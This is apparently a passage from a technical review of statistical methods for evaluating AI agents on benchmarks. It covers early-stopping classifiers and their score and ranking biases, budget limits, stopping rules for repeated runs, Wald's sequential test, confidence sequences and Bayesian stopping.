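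The formula for imputed outcomes reproduces the reported errors. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval wrongly counts 1.24% of all runs as successes (20.4% × 6.1%) and 0.48% as failures (14.4% × 3.3%). The net error is +0.77 points, and Shi and colleagues report an average of +0.8. With the failure classifier alone, the formula gives −2.0 and −0.9 points for the two TerminalBench tests and −0.9 for Toolathlon, all exactly as reported.

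At these rates, one pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would produce about six false successes and two or three false failures. These errors partly cancel in the overall score, but all eight or nine matter to a team that wants to know which tasks the agent can solve.

The average shifts are small partly because of how Shi and colleagues chose the thresholds. They tried six values and recommended, for each benchmark, the lowest one that kept the average shift within about two points. The recommended thresholds were therefore chosen to suit the agents in the study, and a new agent's measured success rate could shift by more.

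Lower thresholds save far more steps. At a threshold of 0.75, EarlyEval saves 63.4% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified, but it wrongly counts 5.9% of runs as successes and 3.6% as failures. Together, these errors should raise the measured success rate by about 2.2 points, yet agents' scores shift by an average of 4.1 points, up or down. This is possible only if some agents gain points while others lose them, so some of the errors cancel between agents rather than within each agent's score.

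### Unequal errors between agents

Suppose two agents both have a true success rate of 60%, evaluators record stopped runs as failures, and the monitor has a false-abort rate of 2% for one agent and 8% for the other. Their scores will be

$$60\%\times 0.98=58.8\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 60\%\times 0.92=55.2\%.$$

Early stopping lowers the agents' measured success rates by an average of 3 points and makes these equally good agents appear to differ by 3.6 points. Adding 3 points to every score would correct the average but not the false difference.

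On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval lowered the measured success rates of the top three agents by 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2 points, but raised the average across all 16 agents by 0.8 points. The other 13 must therefore have gained about 1.1 points on average, so stopping early shrank the top three's measured lead over them by nearly 2 points.

Part of this would happen even if the classifiers were equally accurate for every agent. Let $\psi$ be the share of would-be failures that a monitor wrongly records as successes. The measured rate is then

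$$\theta(1-\varphi)+(1-\theta)\psi=\psi+(1-\varphi-\psi)\,\theta.$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the same formula for language models that grade answers. The bias depends on the agent's true success rate, because a weaker agent has more failures that can be counted as successes and fewer successes that can be counted as failures. With $\varphi$ = 1% and $\psi$ = 4%, an agent with a true success rate of 40% is measured at 42%, while an agent at 80% is still measured at 80%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 38, but the agents' order stays the same.

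If the monitor's error rates differ between agents, early stopping can also change their ranking. Correcting for the monitor's errors can still give the wrong ranking if the correction assumes equal rates. When Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, a correction that assumed equal rates gave high confidence that the worse model was better.

The error rates clearly differ on TerminalBench. Its top three agents all use Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds. The table shows how the failure classifier changed their scores.

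| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Unseen model | Unseen scaffold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Terminus-2 | −3.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Claude Code | −1.2 points | −2.8 points |
| OpenHands | −4.6 points | −1.4 points |
| Average of all 37 agents | −2.0 points | −0.9 points |

In the unseen-model test, early stopping lowered the measured success rate of OpenHands by almost four times as many points as that of Claude Code. The error is $\theta\varphi$, the true success rate times the false-abort rate. Three agents at the top of the same leaderboard can't have success rates that far apart, so their false-abort rates must differ greatly. A developer comparing the two scaffolds would have misjudged the gap between them by 3.4 points. The losses also depend on the training data, since Claude Code had the smallest loss in one test and the largest in the other.

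### Unseen scaffolds

A scaffold largely determines what a run looks like, including how often the agent tests, how long its replies are, and how errors are reported to it. EarlyEval's predictions were less accurate with an unseen scaffold than with an unseen model. At a threshold of 0.85, a well-calibrated classifier should be right at least 85% of the time. The success classifier was right 81.8% of the time with an unseen model and 69.0% with an unseen scaffold.

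With an unseen scaffold, the failure classifier's precision was 91.8%, compared with 88.0% with an unseen model, but it stopped only 11.2% of runs instead of 26.8%. For Claude Opus 4.5 in Terminus-2, it saved just 1.8% of the steps. The total saving in steps at this threshold was 17.7% with an unseen scaffold, compared with 35.4% with an unseen model. An unseen scaffold therefore mainly made EarlyEval catch fewer failures and made its predictions of success less reliable.

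### What the classifiers learn

Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on a held-out agent, but used tasks that were also in EarlyEval's training data. EarlyEval can therefore learn which tasks earlier agents failed. Removing the task description from its inputs barely changed the results, but the files and error messages in a run also reveal the task.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) retrained the released version of EarlyEval on 67,074 runs by one coding model and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. Many of the runs were repeated attempts at the same task. On this data, EarlyEval mostly predicted which tasks were hard. Its AUC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Among runs of the same task, however, its AUC was exactly 0.5 at that point, 0.45 to 0.52 through the first five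 steps, and below 0.58 at the end of the run.

The agent's general ability also helps predict a run's outcome. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, all in mini-SWE-agent. (EarlyEval's first author is a different Shi.) They scored each issue by the share of 16 other models that had failed it. This score uses no information from the run, but it predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.92. Simple text monitors applied to the first 20 steps reached 0.62 to 0.63. Adding the monitors' scores to a prediction based on the issue's difficulty and the model's identity improved it by an amount statistically equivalent to zero.

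Shi and Assunção then compared pairs of models on issues that only one of them solved. When the stronger model succeeded, the monitors gave the failed run the higher failure score in 68% to 69% of pairs. When the weaker model succeeded, they did so in only about 42%. The monitors never received the model's name, but they had evidently learned to identify weaker models from their behaviour and give their runs higher failure scores. Cases where only the weaker model succeeded are common, making up 24.6% of those in which exactly one of two models solved an issue.

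These errors lower an agent's measured success rate when it does better than expected. The risk is greatest on the 64 of the 500 issues that none of the seven models solved.

EarlyEval has more information than these text monitors, especially when it has the reference solution. If an agent makes the correct edit on a supposedly impossible task, the overlap with the reference patch should raise the predicted chance of success. But this helps only if the failure classifier hasn't already stopped the run.

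### Limits on steps and tokens

A benchmark's step limit also cuts runs short. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning that the evaluator knows only that the agent had not succeeded when observation ended. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a limit set in advance, such as 7 steps for HotpotQA or 50 for the customer-service benchmark Tau2-Bench, as administrative censoring, because it doesn't depend on how well the agent seems to be doing. A monitor, however, stops a run because the agent seems to be doing badly. The stopped runs therefore differ from the rest, and an evaluator can't fill in their results by assuming they would have succeeded as often.

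Most of an agent's recorded failures can come from runs that hit a limit. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the model nemotron-3-ultra attempted 30 problems 18 times each under various limits and failed 71 of the 540 attempts. In 59 of those failures, a limit had stopped the agent before it gave an answer. A higher limit might not have helped, because when the experimenters repeated each setting three times, most of the apparent effect of the limits was ordinary variation between runs. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 19% of failed runs on the hacking benchmark Cybench had reached a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but a much larger budget hardly raised one model's success rate.

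Other limits lower the measured success rate substantially. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an enforced token cap lowered coding agents' success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens used per solved task to about a twelfth. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models budgets well above the usual ones and let them submit repeatedly. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per run raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by an average of 11.7 points. On SWE-bench Pro, where the usual budget is already large, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points.

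Applying the same token limit to every run can still affect some tasks and models more than others. *More compute, more capability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled people longer, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. It also found that newer models gain more from a larger budget. AISI estimated that the best current models can maintain an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a person up to about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and up to about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher budget.

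A low limit on run length and a monitor that stops runs early can both make a new model look closer to its predecessors than it is, but the limit is easier to report alongside the score.

### Newer agents that recover late

Suppose that by step 20, a fifth of all runs show the same error several times in a row. Older agents recover in 4% of those runs, so a classifier trained on them predicts a 96% chance of failure for each such run. If the threshold for stopping a run is a 95% chance of failure, the classifier stops all of them. This lowers an older agent's measured success rate by 0.8 percentage points (20% × 4%).

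A newer agent gets into the same trouble equally often but recovers in 30% of those runs. The monitor still stops them, which lowers the agent's measured success rate by 6 points. If the two agents do equally well on all other runs, the newer agent would score 5.2 points higher when every run is completed, but both would score the same under the monitor. The monitor removes exactly the runs in which the newer agent is better, and the recorded results don't show this.

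How realistic this is depends on which errors newer agents can recover from. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7, were beyond recovery by about step 12 and showed the first visible evidence of failure by about step 16. "Beyond recovery" here means that the agent never did recover, and Zhao and colleagues stress that they don't know whether it could have. Their models include Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and a stronger agent might well recover where those two did not.

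Stronger agents also seem harder to predict in general. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained monitors on runs by 17 models and measured the AUC among runs of the same task by the same model. The AUC tended to be lower for more capable models (correlation −0.66). It was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, which is no better than guessing. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the whole cause.

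Methods for shortening benchmarks have a similar problem. Many of them predict a model's full score from its answers to a small set of questions, using patterns in earlier models' answers. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) built such predictors from weaker models and tested them on the top 30% of models. All but one did worse than averaging the results on a random sample of questions.

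*Divergent Paths* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It describes a predictor that compares a run with a few labeled examples, and reports that the predictor works across different models. Using it to stop runs early while training a customer-service agent saved up to 47.3% of the training computation, and the agent did about as well as one trained without early stopping. This is encouraging but may not carry over to evaluation, because an agent can learn well from data with some wrong labels, whereas every wrong label in an evaluation is counted in the score.

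EarlyEval's held-out tests don't settle this question, because they removed one agent at a time from a pool of contemporaries. In practice, a new agent is newer than every agent in the training data. Training only on agents released before a certain date and evaluating later ones could test that case.

### Are rankings enough during development?

Shi and colleagues accept that their method distorts scores, so they recommend it only for development, where a team tests many versions of an agent and mainly wants to know which is better. They say agents should run to completion for leaderboard entries and headline claims.

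Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives a more general reason to rely on rankings. Benchmark scores are already poor measures of absolute ability, because the tasks aren't a representative sample, the graders make mistakes and the scaffold affects the result. Rankings are more robust because they don't change when a distortion stretches or shifts all scores alike. Ndzomga used agents' complete results on eight benchmarks to test how well their results on a subset of the tasks predicted the full ranking. With the best method of choosing tasks, rank correlations with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, even when predictions of the scores themselves became much worse.

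A monitor with the same error rates for every agent would distort scores but preserve rankings, as the formula with $\psi$ shows. But EarlyEval's error rates vary between agents on TerminalBench, so this argument supports its rankings only when the differences between agents are large compared with the differences in error. Ndzomga also recommends full runs after a large jump in capability and when someone needs an absolute score.

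High rank correlations can hide considerable movement. For $n$ agents without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the number of places each agent moves. With 16 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a correlation of 0.991 means that the squares add up to 6, which fits one agent moving past two neighbours. With 37 agents in the unseen-model test on TerminalBench, a correlation of 0.959 means that they add up to about 346. Shi and colleagues report that 59% of the agents (22 of 37) kept their place. The other 15 must have moved by nearly five places each, taking the root mean square. Chance differences between runs can't explain this, because both rankings use the same runs.

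A 1-point shift from early stopping is hard to notice amid the noise in ordinary evaluations. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from one pass varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run of each task is used. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at the setting meant to make models least random. Averaging more passes reduces this noise, but a systematic error stays the same size.

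By a rough calculation, early stopping makes the absolute score no more accurate on a small budget and less accurate on a larger one. The calculation assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points per pass, a systematic error of 0.8 points (EarlyEval's average error on SWE-bench Verified), and a cost proportional to input tokens. The money for one full pass then pays for about 1.5 passes with early stopping. The typical error, which is the square root of the summed squares of the noise and the systematic error, is about 1.5 points with or without early stopping. With money for four full passes, it is 0.75 points for complete runs and 1.0 for early stopping.

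Early stopping works best for comparing two versions of the same agent, because most of the systematic error may be common to both and cancel out in the difference. Rewording one instruction, for example, probably barely changes the false-abort rate. A new scaffold may change it more, as the 3.4-point distortion between OpenHands and Claude Code shows. A prompt that tells the agent to keep trying after repeated errors may also change it, because if the prompt works, more runs will recover late, and the monitor will stop many of them before they do.

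## When can one stop repeating a task, and what does that do to the estimate?

Stopping at the first success doesn't bias the estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, as long as the evaluator would have allowed up to $k$ runs. But it can more than double the apparent pass@1 of a hard task. Giving up after a few failures lowers the apparent pass@1 and can make a hard task look impossible. Sequential tests and confidence sequences let an evaluator check the results after every run and stop at any time, but the evaluator gets wider intervals or an answer to a narrower question. Most research on these methods has used question-answering models, and very little has used agents on long tasks.

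### Stopping at the first success

An evaluator who stops across attempts lets each run finish normally but may skip the remaining runs of a task. If the evaluator allows eight runs per task and moves on at the first success, pass@8 doesn't change, because one success is enough to count the task as solved. This also saves compute, since a task that the agent solves half the time takes about two runs on average instead of eight.

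The trouble starts when someone calculates pass@1 from the same data. If the first success comes at run $N$, the obvious estimate of the task's success rate is $1/N$. Let $p$ be the true rate. The first success comes at run $n$ with probability $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, so without a cap the estimate is on average

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}.$$

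The last step uses the series $-\ln(1-x)=\sum x^n/n$ with $x=1-p$. For a task with a 10% success rate, the average estimate is 25.6%. One time in ten, the agent succeeds on the first attempt and the estimate is 100%. Those cases alone contribute 10 percentage points to the average, which equals the true success rate, and cases where the first success comes later raise it further.

| True success rate | Average estimate, no cap | Average estimate, cap of 8 | Average runs used, cap of 8 |
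|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4.7% | 2.7% | 7.7 |
| 10% | 25.6% | 22.7% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 1.1 |

Pooling the tasks, by dividing all successes by all runs, solves the problem only if every task is equally hard. Otherwise the hard tasks get more runs and so more weight. If the agent solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its true pass@1 is 50%. With a cap of eight runs per task, the task-by-task average is about 59% and the pooled rate is about 23%.

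The usual formula for pass@k doesn't help either. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs an agent 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and, for a task with $C$ successes in $N$ runs, estimates pass@k as

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

This formula is unbiased when $N$ doesn't depend on the outcomes of the runs. If an evaluator applies it to a task whose runs stopped at the first success, then $C=1$, and for $k=1$ it gives $1/N$ again.

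The same thing happens in reverse with pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed, which measures reliability. An evaluator can stop at the first failure without affecting pass^k. But if the evaluator then estimates the failure rate as one divided by the number of runs, the estimated success rate for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will average only 74%.

One can easily avoid the bias from the stopping rule by calculating pass@1 from only the first run of each task. Every task has a first run, so the rule can't affect the result, but the estimate is noisier because it uses fewer runs. Readers often can't tell which calculation a paper used because, as Bjarnason and colleagues complain, papers too rarely state how many runs went into pass@1.

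### Sampling until several successes

Another way to get an unbiased estimate is to continue until the agent has succeeded $r$ times, with $r$ at least 2. If that takes $N$ runs, the estimate is

$$\frac{r-1}{N-1}.$$

In other words, the evaluator leaves out the last run, which is a success by design. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling. To see that the estimate is right on average, note that the $r$-th success comes at run $n$ with probability $\binom{n-1}{r-1}p^r(1-p)^{n-r}$, and that $\frac{r-1}{n-1}\binom{n-1}{r-1}=\binom{n-2}{r-2}$. The average is therefore

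$$p\sum_{n=r}^{\infty}\binom{n-2}{r-2}p^{\,r-1}(1-p)^{n-r}=p.$$

The terms in the sum are the probabilities that success number $r-1$ comes at run $n-1$, and they add up to 1.

If the third success comes at run 21, for example, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%, while the naive calculation gives 3/21, or 14.3%. The formula doesn't work for $r=1$, where the only unbiased estimate is the result of the first run.

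Waiting for $r$ successes takes $r/p$ runs on average, so two successes take an average of 20 runs at a 10% success rate and 200 at 1%. In practice, an evaluator needs to cap the number of runs at some $m$. The estimate stays unbiased if the evaluator uses the ordinary estimate $s/m$ for a task that reaches the cap with $s < r$ successes.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. *ThunderSync* (2026) makes three attempts at each task and resets the environment and the agent's history each time, so the assumption is reasonable there. *VRL-Bench* (2026) also stops at the first success, but lets the agent use what it learned from its earlier failures. The chance of success can then rise from one attempt to the next, so there is no single $p$ to estimate. Stopping at the first success still makes sense for this benchmark, because it measures how well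 an agent learns from trial and error.

The evaluator also has to recognise a success. In *MMG2Skill* (2026), a separate analyser infers from the record of an attempt whether it worked, and the agent stops trying if the analyser concludes that it did. The analyser was accurate on tasks where success is visible, but not in poker, where the cards that decide a hand may stay hidden. *MMG2Skill* recommends either not letting the analyser stop the agent in such cases or using the true result instead.

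### Giving up after repeated failures

Many evaluators would rather save compute on the tasks that an agent keeps failing. If they abandon a task whenever the first five attempts fail, they abandon a task with a 10% success rate 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), and one with a 1% success rate 95% of the time.

Suppose the plan was 20 runs per task, but a task is abandoned and scored zero if its first five runs all fail. A task with a 10% success rate would then get an average score of 5.6%, and one with a 1% success rate would get 0.3%. A task with a 50% success rate would lose only about one point. The bias in pass@20 is larger. An agent with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 runs, but only a 41% chance of one in the first five. Calculating pass@1 from the first five runs of every task would again avoid the bias, but it wouldn't correct pass@20.

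This matters most for claims that a model cannot do something. Five failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 45%. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 consecutive failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Estimating still rarer events requires other methods. For a dangerous ability such as breaking into a computer system, a 10% success rate does not justify saying the model "cannot" do it, because an attacker can try again.

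Failures across many tasks are stronger evidence. If an agent fails all five runs on each of 100 tasks, its average success rate over those tasks is at most 0.6%, again with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't hold if the evaluator chose the 100 tasks because the agent had failed them, for example by starting with 1,000 tasks and listing the 100 with five failures.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, show how consistent failure can mislead. They took 12 failed runs from Terminal-Bench and had three GPT-5.6 models try to recover from the point of failure. Each model tried each of three kinds of recovery eight times per run, for 864 attempts in all. When a single attempt of each kind was used to choose a recovery, the chosen one succeeded 1.4% to 8.3% of the time, depending on the model. At a success rate of 8.3%, five attempts in a row would all fail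 65% of the time.

For the weakest model, two independent sets of attempts agreed on the best kind of recovery in 85.4% of comparisons, but only because every attempt in both sets had failed. This agreement therefore doesn't show that the result is stable. Of the 864 attempts, 487 failed because the model didn't follow the format that the recovery procedure required, so the benchmark never checked the model's work. Those failures are weak evidence about whether the model can do the task.

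*ThunderSync* has a sensible rule for part of this problem. If the infrastructure breaks down, the evaluator records the attempt and replaces it, but mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures.

### Why an ordinary confidence interval fails

An evaluator can't replace a crude fixed rule, such as "stop after five failures", by watching an ordinary confidence interval and stopping when the result looks clear. A 95% interval covers the true value 95% of the time when the evaluator chooses the number of runs in advance. Each additional check gives the interval another chance to miss the true value, and an evaluator who stops as soon as the result looks decisive will tend to stop during a lucky or unlucky streak.

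If two agents are equally good and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each tenth of the data, at least one of the ten tests will wrongly find a difference about 19% of the time. More frequent testing increases this error rate. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated a leaderboard whose operator keeps checking an ordinary confidence interval and stops at the first favourable result. When there was no real difference, the operator still found a difference 61% of the time.

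Stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough can also go wrong. The textbook interval for a success rate $\hat p$ after $n$ runs is $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. If the first five runs all fail, $\hat p=0$ and the interval has zero width, so the evaluator would stop there with an estimate that wrongly appears exact.

One solution is to decide in advance how many times to check the results and to make each test stricter. With ten checks, each test must use a significance level of about 1% to keep the overall error rate at 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this method, which comes from clinical trials, to 206 vision-language models on 31 sets of questions. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points cut evaluation by 80%. Stopping when more data barely narrowed the confidence interval cut it by 44%,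 and the final intervals were 0.13 points wider on either side.

Other rules in their framework stop testing when one model is clearly better, when the difference is too small to matter, or when more testing is unlikely to reveal a useful difference. They did not correct for comparing many pairs of models, which is another source of false results.

### Wald's sequential test

If the question is only which of two rates is closer to the truth, an evaluator can check after every run. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the method in the 1940s. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the two candidate rates, and $x_i$ be 1 if an event occurs in run $i$ and 0 if not. The event could be a success on a hard task, or a failure on an easy one. After $k$ runs, the evidence is

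$$\Lambda_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{p_1^{x_i}(1-p_1)^{1-x_i}}{p_0^{x_i}(1-p_0)^{1-x_i}}.$$

Each term compares how well the two rates predicted the result of one run. The evaluator continues while

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}<\Lambda_k<\ln\frac{1-\alpha'}{\alpha},\qquad \alpha'=\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of choosing $p_1$ when $p_0$ is true, and $\beta$ is the risk of the opposite mistake. Reaching the lower boundary favours $p_0$, and reaching the upper one favours $p_1$.

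With $p_0$ = 5%, $p_1$ = 20% and both error rates 5%, the boundaries are −2.94 and +2.94. A run without an event changes the evidence by $\ln(0.80/0.95)=-0.172$, and a run with one changes it by $\ln(0.20/0.05)=+1.386$. If there are no events, the total passes the lower boundary at run 18 and the test stops. One event cancels about eight runs without one, so a single event delays the stop to run 27. Three events in the first ten runs are enough for the test to accept 20%.

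By Wald's approximation, the test takes 28 runs on average if the true success rate is 5% and 19 if it is 20%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 50. The five-failure rule takes fewer runs, but it would abandon a task with a 20% success rate 33% of the time. At that rate, 18 straight failures happen less than 2% of the time.

The test chooses between rates of 5% and 20% and doesn't estimate the true rate. If the true rate is 11%, the test still picks one of the two, after about 36 runs on average. The share of events in those runs is also a biased estimate, because the test always stops when the results strongly favor one of the two rates.

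Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses Wald's test to check whether an agent got worse after a change to its prompt, model or tools. In the experiments, the test took 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, or 78% fewer. But the agents passed every run, so there was no drop in the pass rate to detect, and the test always stopped after 22, the number of consecutive passes it needed.

The agents also had easy work. In a related set of experiments with the same three kinds of task, an average run used between 106 and 561 tokens, depending on the model. A saving of about half is more realistic when some runs fail. For a test of 90% against 80%, with error rates of 5% and 10%, Bhardwaj's formulas give about 54 runs at either rate, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size. (Bhardwaj reports 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from the formula.)

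### Confidence sequences

An evaluator who wants an estimate, and not just a choice between two rates, can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each run, with the guarantee that

$$\Pr(\text{the true rate is in every interval})\ge 95\%.$$

Since all the intervals are right together, it doesn't matter which one the evaluator stops at, or why.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction, which divides the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes. The interval after $n$ runs gets a share

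$$\delta_n=\frac{6}{\pi^2n^2}\times 0.05,$$

and these shares add up to 5% because $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$. The interval then extends $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_n)/(2n)}$ on either side of the observed rate. After 100 runs that is ±26 points, and after 1,000 runs ±9.5. To reach ±5 points takes about 4,200 runs, while an ordinary interval needs at most 385.

Better methods construct the interval using the betting idea from the section on thresholds. For each candidate rate, a gambler starts with $1 and bets on the runs at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. The evaluator rules out the rate when the gambler's money reaches $20, which is $1 divided by the permitted error of 5%. The remaining rates form the interval.

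To rule out a success rate of 10%, for example, a gambler could bet on failure every time. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet reaches $20 after 29 failures, the same number as in the ordinary calculation, but loses all the money after a single success. A gambler who stakes half needs 56 failures but can keep betting after an occasional success. Much of the research is about how to choose the bets well.

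Intervals that allow stopping at any time are still wider than ordinary ones. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which concerns software for running agents repeatedly, reports upper limits of 6.6% and 7.4% on two error rates for a sample size chosen in advance. On the same data, the limits that allow stopping at any time were 19.2% and 21.4%, roughly three times as high.

Li and colleagues achieved large savings by combining confidence sequences with a way to remove luck from the results. They used 71,439 poker hands played by 15 language-model agents, at a typical cost of $0.07 to $0.30 per hand. Since the probabilities of each card and each of the agent's own actions are known, a program can estimate how much of a win came from luck and subtract it. This cut the variance by a median factor of 54. Without the correction, it took a median of 74 times as many hands to estimate an agent's average winnings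 to within one big blind, a standard unit of stakes.

The factor of 74 comes from a confidence sequence whose guarantee is exact only in the limit of many hands. With one designed to be exact for any number of hands, the uncorrected results needed only 1.37 times as many hands as the corrected ones. An exact method has to allow for the largest possible win or loss, which removing the luck from typical hands does little to reduce. The factor of 74 also measures the benefit of removing luck, not of stopping early, and a coding benchmark has no deck of cards with known probabilities on which to base such a correction.

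### Bayesian stopping

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability for each possible success rate, and updates it after each result to get a posterior. A 97% credible interval is a range that contains 97% of the posterior probability. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AI Security Institute program that stops repeating a task when this interval is narrow enough, by default about 5 percentage points wide.

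The program uses a hierarchical model, which estimates each item's success rate and how much the items differ. It can stop repeating one item while continuing with others, and it ends the whole test when the average is precise enough. It can also end the test if the interval stops narrowing before it reaches the target width.

Pilditch tested it in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass-or-fail, ratings and continuous) with three levels of performance. Most settings had 200 items, each run ten times, for a total of 2,000 trials. Pilditch ran every trial and compared the full result with the result at the point where the program would have stopped. Stopping there would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. With pass-or-fail scores, which most agent benchmarks use, it would have removed 59% to 84% of the trials,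 though none of the models tested was working as an agent.

These savings apply to the average score. With continuous scores, the program stopped after 54 to 142 trials, so it never tried some of the 200 items. Those trials are enough to estimate an average, but they provide no scores for the items it skipped.

Pilditch guards against stopping too soon after a string of failures. If the estimated success rate falls below 1%, the program multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so it has to collect more data. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the weakest model in them scored about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

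The width of the interval is also not a guarantee that it contains the true rate. In simulations of pass-or-fail tests, intervals with a nominal probability of 94% contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. The methods therefore promise different things:

| Method | What the evaluator chooses in advance | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval | Number of runs | Covers the true rate in 95% of evaluations of that size |
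| Planned looks | Maximum number of looks | Keeps the overall error at 5% across those looks |
| Wald's test | Two rates and two error rates | Limits the risk of choosing the wrong one of the two |
| Confidence sequence | Overall error rate | Covers the true rate at every possible stopping point in 95% of evaluations |
| Bayesian interval | Prior, model and target width | Contains the rate with the stated probability if the prior and model are right |

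### Do stopping rules matter to a Bayesian?

Suppose an agent succeeds twice in 20 runs, the second time in run 20. The unbiased estimate of its success rate is 2/20 = 10% if the evaluator had planned 20 runs, but 1/19 = 5.3% if the evaluator had planned to stop at the second success, even though the results are the same.

Many Bayesians find this absurd. For both evaluators, the probability of the results is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^{18}$, and the posterior depends only on that and the prior. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the posterior average is 13.6% in both cases. Pilditch relies on this argument, known as the Stopping Rule Principle, to justify checking the interval repeatedly. (It requires a prior that doesn't depend on the data. Pilditch notes that the program's model for single items breaks this condition, while the model for the average satisfies it.)

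*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) replies that "handling" early stopping can mean several things. It can mean that the calculation ignores the stopping rule, as above. It can mean that the odds are calibrated, so that a hypothesis is true in 19 out of 20 evaluations that end with odds of 19 to 1 in its favor. Or it can mean that false positives stay rare, which confidence sequences guarantee but only some Bayesian methods achieve. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) shows that calibration holds under any stopping rule, but only if the prior doesn't depend on that rule, and several standard default priors do.

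Calibration also holds only on average over the prior. Suppose an evaluator stops each task at its first success and again assumes that all success rates are equally likely. If the tasks' rates really are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the posterior means will be right on average. But if every task has a success rate of 10%, the posterior means will average 27%. They would average 17% if the evaluator instead ran every task ten times, which is the same average number of runs. So the prior causes an error even without early stopping, and early stopping makes it larger.

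Bayesians ask what to believe after these results, while their critics ask how often the procedure misleads people about a given agent. The critics' question seems at least as important for a published benchmark score, because readers don't share a prior and the evaluator may have chosen one for convenience. A hierarchical model helps by estimating task difficulty from the data, but the 80% coverage in Pilditch's simulations shows that it doesn't remove the problem.

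### Evidence from agents

Two further methods from 2026 choose which benchmark questions to ask next. One of them, *CELEUS*, picks the most informative questions, fills in the rest with predictions from a cheaper source, and corrects for some questions being more likely to be picked. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than other methods, and its intervals are valid at any stopping point.

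But *CELEUS* reduces only the amount of grading, and it uses the model's answers to every question in the pool from the start. With an agent, producing those answers takes most of the compute, so the method would save little in its present form. It also assumes that each question has one fixed result, whereas an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask, and build a confidence sequence from the answers. On some of their test data, choosing questions at random did better than the more elaborate rules. Poor predictions and concentrating on a few questions both slow the method down.

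The table separates the studies of agents from the others.

| Study | What the evaluator can stop | Agents? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj | Repeated runs of a task | Yes, on very short tasks | 22 runs instead of 100, all passes |
| Li and colleagues | Poker hands | Yes | 74 times fewer hands after removing luck |
| Pilditch | Questions and repetitions | No | 57% to 97% fewer trials |
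| Arviv and colleagues | Questions | No | 80% lower cost at ±2.5 points |
| *CELEUS* | Grading of answers | No | 54% to 62% fewer than other methods |
| Hsu and Shekhar | Questions | No | Random choice sometimes best |

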